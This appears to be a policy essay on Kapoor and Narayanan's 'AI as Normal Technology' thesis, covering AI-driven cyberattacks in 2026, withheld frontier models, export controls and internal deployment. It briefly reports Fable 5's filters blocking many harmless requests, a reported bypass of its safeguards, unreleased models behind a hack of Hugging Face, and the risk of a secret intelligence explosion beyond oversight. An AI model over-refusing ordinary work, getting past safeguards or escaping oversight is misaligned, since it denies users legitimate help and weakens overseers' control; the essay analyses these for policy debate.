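A faster takeoff shortens T but doesn't change L unless defenders also speed up. An organization that runs a year behind could perhaps cope with yearly doubling, but would be in serious trouble if doubling took three months. In the earlier drug example, a fixed institutional delay only made the benefits late, but here it makes the harm worse, especially when AI improves faster.

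Recent events illustrate both sides of the model, in which AI can improve quickly while organizations change slowly. On December 1, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability," according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and urged organizations to apply fixes within hours and put fewer of their systems on the internet. A large software company might manage that, but a small hospital that has to check each fix against its medical equipment probably could not, at least with its present staff.

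The model overstates the danger in one respect, because attackers who are further ahead of defenders do not always do more damage. Most attackers cannot reach a system that is not connected to the internet, whichever AI model they use, and backups help victims recover from sophisticated attacks as well as crude ones. These measures do not have to improve every time AI does, so they are the best reason to think defenders could cope with a fast takeoff, provided the measures were already in place.

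### Resilience and the record of earlier tools

The NCSC's assessment supports a calmer view of the autumn. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The AI tools are also "noisy" and so easy to detect, though the agency warns that future ones may not be. They work faster and more cheaply than people and can run without breaks, but they give a typical attacker no new kind of capability. The FBI emphasizes that they let people with minimal technical skill run complex operations. Both agencies can be right, because the tools may help beginners a great deal even if they add little for experts.

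Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the security field has absorbed larger shocks than this. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have been "superhuman" at it for years, and anyone could download them for free. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders had the same programs as attackers and better access to the systems being tested. When worms caused billions of dollars in damage across the early internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes.

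The comparison with older programs is strong for finding flaws. Defenders can now run the best models on their own source code, which most attackers never see, and the record number of fixes suggests that software makers are doing this. The comparison is weaker for this autumn's attacks. The older programs found flaws but left most of the rest of an attack to people, while the new tools automate much of that work too. These tools succeed against organizations that knew about weaknesses but had not fixed them.

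If the NCSC is right that good practice would have stopped nearly every attack, then the victims lacked protections that had existed for years, and slow adoption was the cause. It is encouraging that defenders can manage without a scientific breakthrough, but thousands of institutions would have to change their habits quickly, and "AI as Normal Technology" gives strong reasons to expect that they won't.

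Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk." They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at such places and to reward experts who report flaws. They admit that the U.S. government has a poor record on this kind of work, which takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Their remedy for misuse therefore depends on the same slow institutions that their economic argument describes. It would work best if governments began well before the capabilities arrived, and a fast takeoff would leave them less time.

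### Derek Thompson's split verdict

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic part of the thesis but rejects the part about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, U.S. economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. But he asks what would follow if the essay were wrong, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028.

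Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their May essay in reply to Thompson. By their account, he worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many other areas. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can acquire abilities that its developers did not foresee. In his view, this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations," including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. He does not say exactly what those rules would be.

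His position is consistent, because we can infer almost nothing about attackers from slow effects on jobs. In autumn 2026, models that had barely changed total employment were already making crime faster and cheaper. Biological attacks are a harder case for him. Misuse does not depend on slow organizational adoption, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten controls on these now.

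"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that bans would work. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would require ever stricter rules, such as licenses for models and limits on publishing research. The autumn attacks support this view, since many of the attackers used cheap open models that restrictions on the most advanced systems would not have covered.

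But they accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it to prepare, which is what Anthropic intended when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. How much it helps depends on how quickly defenders move. A few months could be enough for a software company to fix its most serious flaws, but would do little for a hospital that needs a year to install the fixes.

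## Models held back from release

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview was the first of several in 2026 to keep a new model from the public because it was too capable. In these cases, faster progress in the laboratory led to slower release. So the spread of AI did depend on the pace of progress, but in a way that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow effects. The companies kept using their strongest models themselves, however, so some effects could arrive without public diffusion.

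### The restrictions of 2026

On April 7, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model could find software flaws that the best human experts would struggle to find, and write code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software.

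On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards to keep it from helping with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Three days later, the U.S. government put export controls on both models after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."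 The government let some U.S. organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time U.S. officials had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 and set the public release for July 9, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief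 executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work. That month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

| Model | Who had to wait | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone except selected organizations | April 7 to June 9, when Fable 5 came out | 9 weeks |
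| Claude Fable 5 | All customers | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except trusted partners | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days |

Meanwhile, on June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told federal agencies to design a more permanent, voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualify.

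By its own terms, the order cannot be read as a licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). But it agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it had reason to doubt that it could safely refuse.

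### Weeks of delay and decades of diffusion

These delays are far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Twenty years is more than 100 times as long as the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. As in the drug example, delaying every model by the same amount would postpone change without slowing it.

Most employers probably lost little from the restrictions. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so customers lost only what Fable 5 added to them, which matters mainly to heavy users.

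Restrictions could slow diffusion much more if each new model needed more safety work before release than the last. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months. The first needs three months of safety work, the second six, the third nine, and so on. The public then gets a new model every six months, half as often as the company finishes one, and falls further behind the company's latest model.

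For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Some insiders think researchers can solve the safety problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the companies have announced no permanent ban, so this is evidence of serious internal doubt rather than of a settled policy. If the doubters prevailed, the strongest models would be held back indefinitely.

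Companies can also hold back particular abilities instead of a whole model. Fable 5 gave the public most of the underlying model's abilities but withheld much of its help with hacking. Its filters also blocked many harmless requests, and Anthropic's June fix blocked still more during routine coding. This approach lets useful abilities spread quickly only when developers can separate them from the dangerous ones.

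### Friction as a policy choice

People chose these delays and can reverse them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. No technical limit determined these numbers, and another president could change them.

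This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it "as much a prescription as a prediction," and they expect people to use the time between an invention and its effects to shape those effects. Officials and companies did this in 2026. But if governments held back strong models for ten years and the economy changed slowly, nobody could tell whether AI would have spread slowly without the restrictions.

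Narayanan and Kapoor also don't favor every restriction that slows diffusion. In their May essay on government intervention, they list three features that make a measure "extraordinary" and so in need of stronger justification. The measure restricts people because of harm officials expect rather than harm that has happened. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency powers or executive orders.

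They wrote this three weeks before the government's June order against Anthropic, but the order seems to have all three features. Anthropic said it knew of no harm from the reported weakness, the burden fell on the company and its customers, and officials acted on national security grounds through a letter that gave no details of their concern. Early government testing is much milder than such an order, and Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release could help if officials do it well.

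The companies also accept some limits on releases. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default," because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks. The executive order tries to reduce that problem by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

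Competition discourages companies from holding back models, because a company that does so loses sales while most of the benefit goes to other people. In late February, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). By September, Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers had complained about refusals, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

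Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure to release. If they stay only months behind the best closed models, a company that restricts its own model for a year would spend most of that year withholding capabilities people could get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned policymakers about powerful open models. The companies may be right about the danger, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that they would also benefit from tighter scrutiny of these competitors.

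Reversals of this kind have happened before. In the 1990s, the U.S. government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to rely on encryption. A policy barrier can therefore disappear much faster than one that can only be overcome by rebuilding factories or retraining workers.

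### Whether a model inside its developer counts as deployed

Developers can still use models that they hold back from the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Its staff used both models "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release Model 2, though not necessarily because it was dangerous. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release.

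The longer a company keeps a model to itself, the further it gets ahead of everyone else. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, then

developer's lead = 2^(months of delay / 3.6)

With a one-month delay, the developer's best model has a time horizon about 1.2 times as long as that of the best model outsiders can use. The ratio rises to about 3 with a six-month delay and about 10 with a one-year delay. These figures are rough because time horizons measure only one kind of ability, but they show why a delay that hardly matters when progress is slow could leave outsiders far behind when it is fast.

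Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They do not say whether a developer's own use counts as deployment.

If a laboratory's internal use of a model counts as deployment, it remains true that AI has its effects when it is deployed, but the time between development and deployment almost disappears because laboratories use their new models at once. The guide's "long causal chain" between a capability and its effects becomes very short, and few people can intervene, most of them employees of the company. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to worry less about the speed of development would then be unsafe for any risk that begins inside a laboratory, because a laboratory that developed models faster would also deploy them faster.

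This answer also affects their concession about strong AGI being "developed and deployed" within a decade. If internal use counts as deployment, a company could meet that condition without any outside customers.

If internal use does not count as deployment, then some benefits and risks have already arisen without deployment. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. At Anthropic, AI had probably already sped up the research that produces the next models.

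Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the mathematical results reached the world through publication, which is a kind of deployment. That is reasonable, but it means that a model's output can spread while the model itself remains unreleased. Mills describes a plan in which companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and instead offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics, so the public might feel the effects of a model it could never use directly.

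Many of these effects would still be slow. If an unreleased model designed a promising drug, the drug would need the same trials as any other. A mathematical proof is useful to mathematicians at once, but it has little economic effect until someone builds something with it. The diffusion argument applies to what a model produces as well as to the model itself, so it still covers most economic benefits.

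The diffusion claim does not apply to risks in the same way as it does to economic effects. A model can hack systems or speed up AI research without having any customers. The most defensible version of the thesis would count internal use as deployment and keep Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion. Large economic effects would still require diffusion, but serious risks could arise from deployment alone, even within one company. This version gives up the claim that slow diffusion protects society from the risks as well as the economic effects.

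Anthropic's response to Mills supports counting internal use. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would delay public access, but they would not by themselves limit how OpenAI uses a model before release.

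### The danger of a secret intelligence explosion

Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team had already agreed in their Asterisk statement that a secret intelligence explosion, "or anything remotely similar," would be dangerous. They disagree about how likely one is, but both sides want governments to watch for one.

They propose that companies quickly tell the public about new capabilities, safety incidents, test results and their methods for keeping models under control. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent auditors who examine models during training as well as at the end. These measures would apply before release, while only the company can use the model.

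The restrictions of 2026 mostly do not cover models held back from release. The executive order's 30-day period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so a company with no plan to release a model, such as Anthropic with Model 2, would have no date to count back from. The framework lets developers ask the government to assess models still in development but doesn't require them to. Anthropic's promise, made after the June dispute, to give government testers early access also concerns the period before a broad release.

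The export controls did apply within Anthropic, because they covered employees who were foreign nationals. This shows that the government can restrict a company's internal use of its models. But the controls restricted people by nationality and did not limit what the remaining staff, or the models themselves, could do.

Outsiders know something about Model 2 because Anthropic disclosed it in a public risk report and gave METR access to internal data. But Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Keeping future models internal would make outside scrutiny even harder, since customers and independent researchers find many strengths and faults only by using a model. The Asterisk statement lists this kind of learning among the benefits of diffusion.

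If companies kept models for internal use only, that would also test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI needs feedback from the world to become strong AGI. If they are right, models that few outsiders use should eventually improve more slowly, except at tasks a laboratory can check itself. It would count against the claim if such models kept improving just as fast at open-ended work. Outsiders could find this out only if the companies published the results.
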